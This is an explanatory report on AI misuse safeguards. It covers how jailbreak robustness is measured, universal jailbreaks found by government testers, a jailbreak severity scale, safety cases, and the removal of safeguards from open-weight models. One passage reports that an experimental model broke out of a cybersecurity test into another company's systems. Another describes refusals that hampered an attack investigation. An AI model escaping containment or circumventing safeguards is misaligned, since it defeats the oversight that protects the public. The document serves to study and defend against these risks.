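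Extra layers also slow attackers down and give the developer more chances to notice them. With one layer that misses 10% of attacks, an attacker needs an average of 10 tries to succeed. With the two correlated layers, the average rises to about 18, and most of the failed tries may leave an alarm in the logs. If an account ban stops the attacker after five tries, the chance of success is 41% with one layer, 25% with two correlated layers and 5% with two independent ones. The ban depends only on detecting the failed tries that come before a successful one, so it can help even when every layer has the same weakness, unless the attacker opens another account.

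Making a jailbreak harder to find deters some attackers more than others. If finding one takes an expert days, most people will give up, but a well-funded group may not. The expert can also share a universal jailbreak with people who could never have found it. Bengio and colleagues saw some evidence in 2025 that circumventing safeguards was becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them, although their main example was the corruption of training data, not attacks on deployed models. The delay from adding layers is most useful if the developer uses it to find the attack and fix the weakness before the method spreads.

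## How robustness is measured

A developer that relies on safeguards to delay attackers needs to know how long the delay is. Testers measure it by attacking the system themselves or paying others to do so, and the result depends heavily on the method of attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, gave safe answers to 94.3% of one set of severe biology requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the same model refused only 10.3% of a second set, which attacking models had written specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. Both tests covered the model alone, without the classifiers around it.

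### What a test has to fix in advance

Testers first have to choose the harmful tasks. In spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. OpenAI had supplied those requests, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A developer knows best what its safeguards should block, but it may leave out dangers it has not thought of.

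The test also needs to specify the attacker's skill, available time and kind of access. An ordinary customer sees only the model's answers. When AISI tested GPT-5.6, it could also read the reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse, the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the classifiers' label for each message. OpenAI calls this grey-box access. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer than AISI did, although a real attacker may have months.

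The version tested matters because developers keep changing their safeguards. The Decoder reported that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI broke them, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The published result therefore describes safeguards that OpenAI had since changed.

Testers have to define what counts as a successful circumvention before they see any results. Otherwise a developer can change the definition to exclude an embarrassing result, or a critic can stretch it to cover almost any answer.

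A good test also includes harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they also refused harmless requests nearly five times as often, allowing 95.3% of them, down from 99%.

### One system, several success rates

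Suppose 20 attackers each make five attempts at each of ten harmful tasks, or 1,000 attempts in all. Thirty attempts succeed. They come from three of the attackers and involve only four of the tasks. The same test then gives four different rates:

| What the tester counts | Result | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attempts that succeeded | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |
| Tasks on which any attempt succeeded | 4 of 10 | 40% |
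| Attackers who succeeded at least once | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Attackers who succeeded on all ten tasks | 0 of 20 | 0% |

A developer could truthfully advertise the 3% and a critic the 40%. The rate per attempt helps a company predict how much harmful material will get through in a day. The rate per task is more relevant if a single answer could do serious damage, but it rises with the number of attempts, so it means little unless the tester states that number.

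OpenAI reports results for different numbers of attacker attempts. In its multi-turn tests, when an attacker gets *n* attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving harmful help in all *n*. This standard is demanding, and it is fairer for a service that lets people try again.

Rates per attacker can be misleadingly low when attackers can share what they find. In Anthropic's 2025 public challenge, one of the 339 participants who got past at least one question found a universal jailbreak. That is only 0.3%, but others could use the method if that participant published it. AISI therefore reports how much expert time it takes to find a universal jailbreak, which is closer to the effort an attacker needs.

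### Fixed tests, searches, experts and bounties

The cheapest test is a fixed set of attacks, which anyone can run on many models and repeat later. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes one that covers 39 text models and five that also accept images. It scores the safety of each model's answers to ordinary harmful requests, applies a standard set of jailbreaks, and scores the answers again with the same automated evaluator. MLCommons calls the difference the resilience gap. The gap should be reported with both scores, because a model that falls from 99% safe to 80% has a gap of 19 points, while one that falls from 60% to 50% has a gap of only 10 but is much less safe.

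Fixed sets also go out of date. Developers can train against known attacks, and a set built to defeat old models will make a new one look good. On OpenAI's fixed cybersecurity set, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the attacks and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. On high-risk biology, the figures were 5.8% and 97.3%. The system card explains that the older models' low scores are expected because of how OpenAI chose the prompts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days earlier, gave the cybersecurity figures without that explanation. Some of the improvement is probably real, because half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to make training data. Astra also did better against adaptive attackers.

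Automated adaptive tests replace the fixed list with a program that keeps changing its attack in response to what the system does. OpenAI ran such searches for GPT-5.6 for the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 chips running for a year. These searches can try far more variations than people can, but they tend to explore only the kinds of attack people set them up to find. This limitation mattered in tests of GPT-6 Astra, where old jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no working exploits, but searches for new techniques found further jailbreaks that got help with exploit development. OpenAI says it has since added mitigations for these.

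Expert red-teamers can notice weaknesses that nobody thought to search for. AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours, despite all the computing power OpenAI had used. But experts are scarce, and their results depend on who they are and what they can see. Four private organisations found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, although OpenAI's own searches did get forbidden help from the model. The organisations received feedback on which safeguard had blocked them, but OpenAI's testers could also read the model's reasoning and the internal policies, which may explain part of the difference.

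A public bounty brings in more people and a wider range of ideas, but its results are hard to interpret because nobody knows who stayed away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks require participants to sign confidentiality agreements and be graded against a rubric they cannot see. Some capable people may refuse those terms, and a criminal who finds a jailbreak has little reason to report it. If a bounty receives no reports, the safeguards may have held, or the terms may have put people off. They add that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

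### Whether the answer is any use

Most tests need a grader, usually another AI model, to decide whether an attack succeeded. Graders tend to give higher scores to answers with features that are easy to see in a text, such as the absence of a refusal, a confident tone or extensive technical detail. They can't carry out the instructions in an answer to check that they work, and a jailbroken model may produce an answer that looks complete but contains an error that would ruin the attempt. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because it does not capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

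Small grading errors add up when an attacker has many tries. If a grader wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes, and a task counts as broken after a single success, then after 100 attempts the chance of a false result is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

so a perfectly robust model would appear to fail on most tasks. OpenAI notes that at high attacker budgets both the model and the grader have to hold up in every attempt. Graders can make the opposite mistake as well, for instance by missing a harmful answer in a code they do not recognise.

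It is better to ask how much of the model's ability an attacker keeps. The tester gives the same tasks to the same model without safeguards and compares the scores. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol with CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and the best universal jailbreak from its automated searches:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
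| Jailbreak, safeguards on, before fixes | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards on, after fixes | 0% |

The second row shows that the jailbreak barely lowered the model's score when blocking was off. The safeguards must therefore account for nearly all of the drop to 10%, rather than the jailbreak confusing the model so badly that it could no longer do the tasks. An attacker who got through before the fixes kept about 12% of the model's ability on these tasks (10.0 / 83.6). The final zero applies only to this one attack, which OpenAI had already studied.

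The comparison works well in cybersecurity because a computer can check whether a task is done. In biology, testers mostly have to rely on experts and rubrics. AISI scores laboratory protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means the protocol lacks an essential component. To check the scores, AISI had a selection of the protocols tried in a laboratory.

Even a model that keeps all its ability may add little to what an attacker could find elsewhere, so a second comparison is needed, against those other sources. In one AISI study, people without a scientific background tried to write a virus-related laboratory protocol. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). That is considerable uplift in writing a protocol, but carrying one out is harder.

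Few outsiders can make the first comparison, because it requires a copy of the model without its safeguards. OpenAI gave AISI such "helpful-only" versions for its biology tests and switched off individual safeguards so that AISI could probe the others. An independent researcher with an ordinary account has to guess what the unprotected model would have said.

### What the UK AI Security Institute has found

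By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. It says these jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information that was nearly as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The same report contains the best-known evidence that safeguards are improving. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, attacking both with requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI calls this a roughly 40-fold increase in expert effort and expects a novice would need far longer.

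The increase is encouraging, although seven hours is only about one working day for one expert. It also comes from one test of each system, and the time to find a jailbreak depends partly on luck. If the two systems were equally strong and the chance of success were the same in every minute, the second test would take at least 42 times as long as the first in about 2% of cases (1/43). Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. But if each system had its own constant chance of success per minute, a true difference of 5-fold or 300-fold would also fit the result.

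Biological misuse is also among the best-defended subjects. AISI found it much easier to break the same model's safeguards on other subjects. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and some malicious requests needed no jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Across the models in a public attack competition, scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (*R*² = 0.097). AISI concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

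Its published results for 2026 concern cybersecurity:

| System | AISI's result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Universal jailbreak after six hours of work, including on tasks with many steps |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Jailbreak for single questions within hours; after about two more days, partial success on attacks with several steps |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, including on long tasks |

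The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's abilities on public tests of offensive hacking. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks AISI had reported by launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. Fable 5 was more resistant to attacks with several steps, although AISI had not finished testing when the model went on sale. None of these times can be added to the 40-fold trend, because the subject, the access and the definition of success all differ from those in the earlier pair of tests. The safeguards section of the September GPT-6 Astra card describes no test by AISI.

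### What finding nothing proves

One working jailbreak proves that a system has a weakness. A failed search cannot prove that it has none, but under the right conditions it limits how common successes can be. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with no successes, set this chance to 5%:

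(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If 3,000 attempts to circumvent a safeguard all fail, testers can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about one in 1,000, because a higher rate would have given them less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes. Statisticians call this shortcut, dividing three by the number of attempts, the rule of three. Stronger claims require many more attempts, since a limit of one in a million would take three million failures.

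The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that future attackers will resemble the testers. Fable 5 had about 2,000 unsuccessful bounty submissions before its launch, which would put the success rate for similar submissions below about 0.15%. AISI's success within hours doesn't contradict that limit, because AISI was a different kind of attacker.

Attempts by one person are not independent either. Suppose 30 people make 100 attempts each and all 3,000 fail. If the main uncertainty is whether a person will think of a good idea, the sample size is 30, and the upper limit on the share of similar people who would succeed is 9.5%. For the four private organisations that found nothing in GPT-6 Astra, the same formula gives a limit of 53%. Even if they were a random sample of red-teaming firms, their failure would be consistent with half of all such firms succeeding.

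Human attackers also learn as they go. Someone might fail 400 times while working out how a classifier behaves, then find a method that works nearly every time. A test that stopped at the 400th attempt would put the success rate below 0.75%, just before it rose to almost 100%. Something similar happened in Anthropic's 2025 challenge, where every complete success came in the last two days. It is therefore better to report a failed search by people as the effort spent, such as "three experts with this access found nothing in 40 hours", which leaves open whether they would have succeeded with more time.

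### A scale for severity

When a search finds a jailbreak, the developer has to decide how serious it is. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, after a dispute with the US government over a reported jailbreak had taken Fable 5 offline. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, described the scale as a way for companies and governments to discuss such risks. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are helping to draft it. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, it is explicitly modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

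The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What earns a zero | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | No gain over existing tools | Expert-level results, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many kinds of attack |
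| Ease of weaponisation | How little work it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | A great deal of skilled work remains | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the scores gives one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding the scores makes sense if each axis works roughly like a logarithm, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them. A jailbreak twice as powerful and three times as easy to obtain would then count as six times as serious. A zero on most axes adds nothing to the sum, but a zero for capability gain ends the scoring and makes the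 jailbreak informational, however well known or easy to use it is.

Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has produced a dangerous unknown flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with other open findings. A company under commercial pressure therefore can't reduce a high level after calculating it, although it can still be lenient when it scores the axes.

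A severity level needs a date because the first axis, capability gain, depends on what other tools can do at the time. In Anthropic's Log4Shell comparison, the model does the same thing in every case. In the two hypothetical cases set in December 2021, the jailbreak gives attackers something no other tool could, so capability gain is above zero and the other three axes count. In the present-day case, every scanner already detects the flaw, so capability gain is zero and the scoring stops at CJS-0.

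A researcher who wants to demonstrate a jailbreak responsibly will probably use an old, harmless flaw. A score based only on that demonstration would show zero capability gain, even if the jailbreak would also help find unknown flaws. Measuring the real gain requires testing the jailbreak on hard, unsolved problems, which usually only the developer can do safely.

Discoverability is also a problem because a technique known only to one trusted reporter scores zero on that axis. If an expert found it in six hours, another expert could too. The score also rises when a researcher publishes the technique, even though the technique is the same. This scoring is sensible for prioritizing urgent repairs, but it makes the level a poor measure of how weak the safeguard was.

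Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other developers to adopt it and extend it beyond cybersecurity. Their main objection is that developers do the grading. Developers like to say that their models withstood outside attack, so they have a reason to rate a successful attack as minor, and a jailbreak that one company considers critical may seem minor to another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers should be able to appeal to an independent expert, and that developers should publish how often they overrule the expert. Eventually they want an independent organisation to do the grading. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and might benefit from such a system, but the conflict of interest he describes is real. A shared scale would at least let two graders see where they disagree by comparing their scores on each axis. OpenAI said in September 2026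 that it too was working with industry partners on a common rating system.

### From measurements to a safety case

A developer needs a safety case to establish whether a model is safe enough to release, because none of these measurements can establish that. AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. It published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards in February 2025 and an example safety case for such safeguards in May 2025.

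A safety case for misuse starts from a claim, such as "this model will cause less than a stated amount of extra harm each year". It then describes who might cause the harm and how, and uses evidence to estimate how many of them would get through. In a very simple version, the expected number of harmful incidents a year is

*H* = *N* × *a* × *b* × *c*

where *N* is the number of people who would try, *a* the share who would put in enough effort to find a jailbreak, *b* the share who would finish before the developer bans them or fixes the weakness, and *c* the share who could turn the answers into real harm. With invented values of 1,000 people, 5%, 20% and 1%, the result is 0.1, or one incident every ten years.

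The time experts need to find a jailbreak informs *a*. If red-teamers find that a jailbreak takes ten minutes instead of seven hours, perhaps 80% of those people would persist instead of 5%, and the estimate rises to 1.6 incidents a year. Monitoring tests and records of how quickly the developer fixes flaws inform *b*. Comparisons with the unprotected model and with ordinary internet use inform *c*. No safeguard test measures *N*, which has to come from intelligence about criminals and hostile states. The formula also fails if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, because *a* then rises sharply for everyone at once.

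OpenAI's published summary of its safeguards for GPT-5.6 makes a similar argument. OpenAI reasons that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that if an attacker needs a new jailbreak for each, the effort soon becomes prohibitive. It therefore worries less about jailbreaks for individual tasks and concentrates on universal ones. AISI then weakened this argument by finding universal jailbreaks that lasted through long tasks. Fixing those jailbreaks did not restore the argument, since AISI expected to find more like them.

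The case for releasing GPT-5.6 therefore had to rely more on *b*, how reliably OpenAI notices an attack and how fast it responds. On deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system detected 94.8% of high-risk biology conversations and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity conversations. Missing about a fifth of the cybersecurity conversations matters less if an attacker needs many exchanges, unless the jailbreak evades the monitor every time. A convincing case would also need to include the usual time between a new jailbreak's first use and its repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish part of that interval, the time to fix, for every model.

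## Models with downloadable weights and models hosted by others

A developer can fix a weakness for every user only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. Some developers give up that control by publishing a model's weights (its parameters), which lets anyone download, run and change the model. Chinese companies do this with some of their best models. According to The Decoder, AISI has estimated that these open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

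### What is left of each layer

If the server administrator ran a downloaded model on her own machine, she would need no account, so nobody could check her identity or ban her. The only log would be the one she chose to keep. She could install a classifier to screen requests and answers, or the layered defence that Bayoumi and colleagues tested on open-weight models. A company that serves the public has good reasons to install such safeguards, but someone planning an attack would leave them out.

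Updates to open-weight models are also optional. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody can recall the copies people already have (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). By contrast, when Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 after its launch, no customer had to install anything.

Refusal training is the only layer that comes with the weights, and researchers have firmly established that further training can undo it. For GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) announced in August 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. Many people can avoid even that cost by downloading a model that someone else has modified. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging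 Face explicitly trained to lack safeguards. A pilot test described by CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal, found almost no guardrails left on modified models of this kind.

Some open-weight models have safeguards that are easy to circumvent even before anyone modifies the models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests, and never got past those on Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but government testers saw something similar in another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits in tests by AISI and its American counterpart.

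The developer's main remaining control is the decision whether to publish the weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how OpenAI, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, trained a copy to perform malicious tasks and tested what it could do. That is the right version to test because it resembles what an attacker would have. OpenAI concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Transformer objects that this standard loosens whenever a competitor releases a stronger model, and that no outsider oversaw the decision.

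Z.ai initially released GLM-5.3 only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). A delay like this gives defenders time to fix flaws, but it does not change what the model can do once the weights are public.

### Removing dangerous material

Since refusals are easy to remove, a developer may try to keep the dangerous ability out of the model altogether. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. It then measured how often the model could exploit real software flaws. Constantin reports these scores:

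| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. This left it slightly behind DeepSeek's model, so on this test the release offered attackers little that they could not already download. But the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Without the cuts, its score would have been 57.2 points higher than K3's, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that gain.

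One likely reason is that hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. The timing of the cuts may also matter. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the model as K3's base with substantially more training. If Moonshot removed the material only from that later training, whatever K3 had already learned about attacks stayed in the weights.

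The 81% score also comes from an unmodified copy, so it does not show how much further training an attacker would need to recover the missing 9.5 points.

### How long removal lasts

Unlearning methods try to suppress knowledge that a model already has, but Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse them. Filtering a subject out of the training data holds up better, because the model never learns the subject and an attacker has to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the best methods applied after training.

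Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to improve on filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained small models from scratch, after removing the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. Training normally adjusts a model's parameters θ to reduce its loss *L*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. After every 50 ordinary steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step in the opposite direction, using some of the removed documents. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

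ordinary text: θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ)

medical text: θ ← θ + *c*η∇*L*(θ)

where ∇*L* is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, η sets the size of the step and *c* sets the strength of the suppression. The model gets better at predicting ordinary text while the extra steps push it to get worse at medicine.

Glarou and Jaggi then played the attacker. They trained each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did, and counted the tokens this took:

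| Method | Model with 113 million parameters | Model with 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Filtering whole documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| The same, followed by unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering individual medical tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the larger model, recovery took about 20 times as much training after suppression as after filtering alone. Suppression barely affected the model's predictions of general text, but it did some damage in biology, the most closely related subject. Its advantage over filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging because leading models are far larger.

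The protection was still small in absolute terms. The larger model learned from roughly 20 billion tokens, and undoing the suppression took about 0.01% of that. However, a model that predicts medical papers well has not necessarily regained its medical ability. After a longer attack, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtered documents, but no worse than the one with filtered tokens.

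Filtering looks much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies used different models and subjects, so their token counts are not comparable. *Deep Ignorance* also suggests that finding good training data may be the hardest part for attackers. If so, removal should work better for rare specialist knowledge, such as parts of weapons biology, than for hacking, where much of the material is public. Removal also cannot stop a user from pasting the missing information into a request.

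### Evidence of harm so far

The clearest evidence of harm concerns image generators. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight ones have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Casper says this is because offenders can run them offline on their own devices, where there are few opportunities for moderation.

The evidence is weaker for language models. In November 2026, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They cite break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker evidently found an open-weight model useful,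 but the case does not show that the break-ins would have failed without it.

The chairs also warn that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Their 12 recommendations include an "AI bill of materials", a list of what a product's AI contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). A bill of materials would help an honest company find out which safeguards it has inherited, but neither measure would do much to stop a criminal from misusing a downloaded copy.

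CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, cites researchers who say that open-weight models are helping China close the AI capability gap with the United States. But it opens with the revelation that someone had used Claude, a closed model, "in ways that could support" biological weapons. The developer of a closed model can check its records for such misuse, but developers have no records of how people use downloaded copies of open-weight models.

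In one test, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Yet Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, over a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. This absence of known attacks is the best argument that critics have exaggerated the danger. It counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about smaller or later attacks, because investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran.

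### The case for publishing weights

In summer 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall writes in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that when Hugging Face investigated, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. False positives are most serious when they hamper the victim of an attack, as these refusals did. A vetted-access programme might have solved the problem, but a company may not have time to apply during an emergency.

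Open weights also let outsiders examine a model closely. Qi and colleagues, for example, relied on them to study shallow safety training. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher, told Hall that academics who study offensive capabilities find it much harder to get special access to closed models than those who study defence do.

Companies mostly choose these models for more ordinary reasons. The House chairs found that they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. The administrator could also ask about her server without sending its configuration to anyone, an advantage the US agency NTIA recognised in its report on open models. She could keep using her copy if the developer withdrew the model, as Anthropic temporarily did with Fable 5, but this independence covers only the version she has. The House chairs say new licences require some large commercial users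 to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

Supporters of open models also worry about who controls closed ones. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, cited in *Media Monitor* (2026), says the clearest argument for openness is preventing a mass concentration of power. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious users, since developers elsewhere would still publish theirs. His argument is strong against a ban in one country but weaker against delaying release. Fasano and colleagues say that the limited release of Mythos Preview let defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had similar models.

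### When another company hosts or deploys the model

Between a developer's own service and a copy on a private machine, there are many arrangements in which several companies share the work. The developer trains the model, a host runs it on its computers, and a deployer builds it into a product. Each can apply different safeguards:

| Arrangement | Who can screen requests and answers | Who can see the logs | Who can suspend whom |
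|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model sold through a cloud host | Developer and host, as their contract provides; the customer can add filters | Host; developer if the contract allows | Host can suspend the customer; developer can withdraw the model or press the host to act |
| Closed model inside another firm's product | Developer and deployer | Deployer; developer or host sees the requests but may not know who sent them | Deployer can ban one user; developer or host can cut off the whole product |
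| Open-weight model on rented computers | Deployer, and the host if it offers screening | Deployer, and the host if its service records requests | Deployer can ban users; host can close the deployer's account, but the deployer can move its copy elsewhere |

In the first two arrangements, the developer still trains the model to refuse requests and can replace it with a safer version. How much of the traffic the developer can see depends on its contracts. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, which also covers other companies' services, shows that a developer can make monitoring a condition of sale. A developer is less able to insist on monitoring when the host is also a major investor, as Amazon is in Anthropic.

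The deployer usually knows best what the product is for. A travel company's assistant has no reason to discuss pathogens or run code, so the company can block both without annoying many customers. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an agent receives and whether it runs in an isolated environment. These limits protect users of both open-weight and closed models if the deployer chooses to apply them.

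Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US providers' computers, and one assistant handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. Alibaba therefore has no customer account to suspend, and Airbnb and the US providers control the everyday safeguards, regardless of who is legally responsible.

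A developer can regain some influence through its licence. Kimi K3's licence requires certain companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed, but it exempts internal use. Moonshot could use such agreements to demand screening or logs from large hosts. If a host refused, Moonshot would have to enforce the contract, because it could not switch the model off.

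TechInformed also reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to decide, before connecting an AI agent to real data, who owns it, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. However, in January 2026 Vicens reported in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* that thousands of servers were running open models outside the major platforms' security controls, and that researchers had found hundreds of models with their guardrails removed. Hackers could take over such a server and use its model, and anyone who traced the activity would first find the server's owner.

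## What safeguards cost, and how competition and investors affect them

A safeguard adds expense and delay for the company that applies it, and gives some customers a worse answer than they wanted. Much of the benefit goes to people who never use the service, such as those whose servers would otherwise be hacked. A developer that considered only its own finances would therefore probably spend less on safeguards than the public would want.

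Misuse can still harm the developer. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it warned that if its models caused harm, it might face lawsuits, regulatory penalties, damage to its reputation and lost customers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). It also acknowledged that commercial goals and competitive pressure influence its safety decisions.

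It is hard to establish how much competition and investors influence safeguards. Companies usually announce a change to a safeguard and give a reason, but they rarely publish the discussion that led to it. Claims that money or a rival caused the change therefore tend to rest on timing, which is weaker evidence than internal documents.

### The bill for an invented service

Suppose a service costs $1 billion a year to run and earns $2 billion. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers increased computation by 23.7%, which would cost this service $237 million a year. The 2026 system, which screens traffic with a probe first, adds roughly 1%, or $10 million. The other assumptions here are invented:

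| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| Computing, 2025 classifiers | 23.7% overhead | $237 million a year |
| Computing, 2026 classifiers | 1% overhead | $10 million a year |
| Staff | 53 reviewers at $150,000 each | $8 million a year |
| Refused customers | 2% of customers leave | $20 million a year |
| Later release | One month | $83 million, once |

The last two amounts are lost revenue minus the running costs that the company saves. Computing costs more than everything else combined with the older classifiers, but it is a minor expense with the newer ones, where the larger costs come from refusing customers and delaying release. A delay costs less than the table shows if customers use an older model in the meantime, and more if they move to a competitor and stay there.

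Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models.

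Users also bear part of the cost. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company charges for requests blocked before any answer appears if they concern biology, copying models or building advanced AI. It charges separately for the fallback model's answer. Anthropic says it charges for these blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that false positives are rarest in these categories. Blocked cybersecurity requests are free unless the answer has already begun, so a biology student would pay for a mistaken block but the server administrator usually would not.

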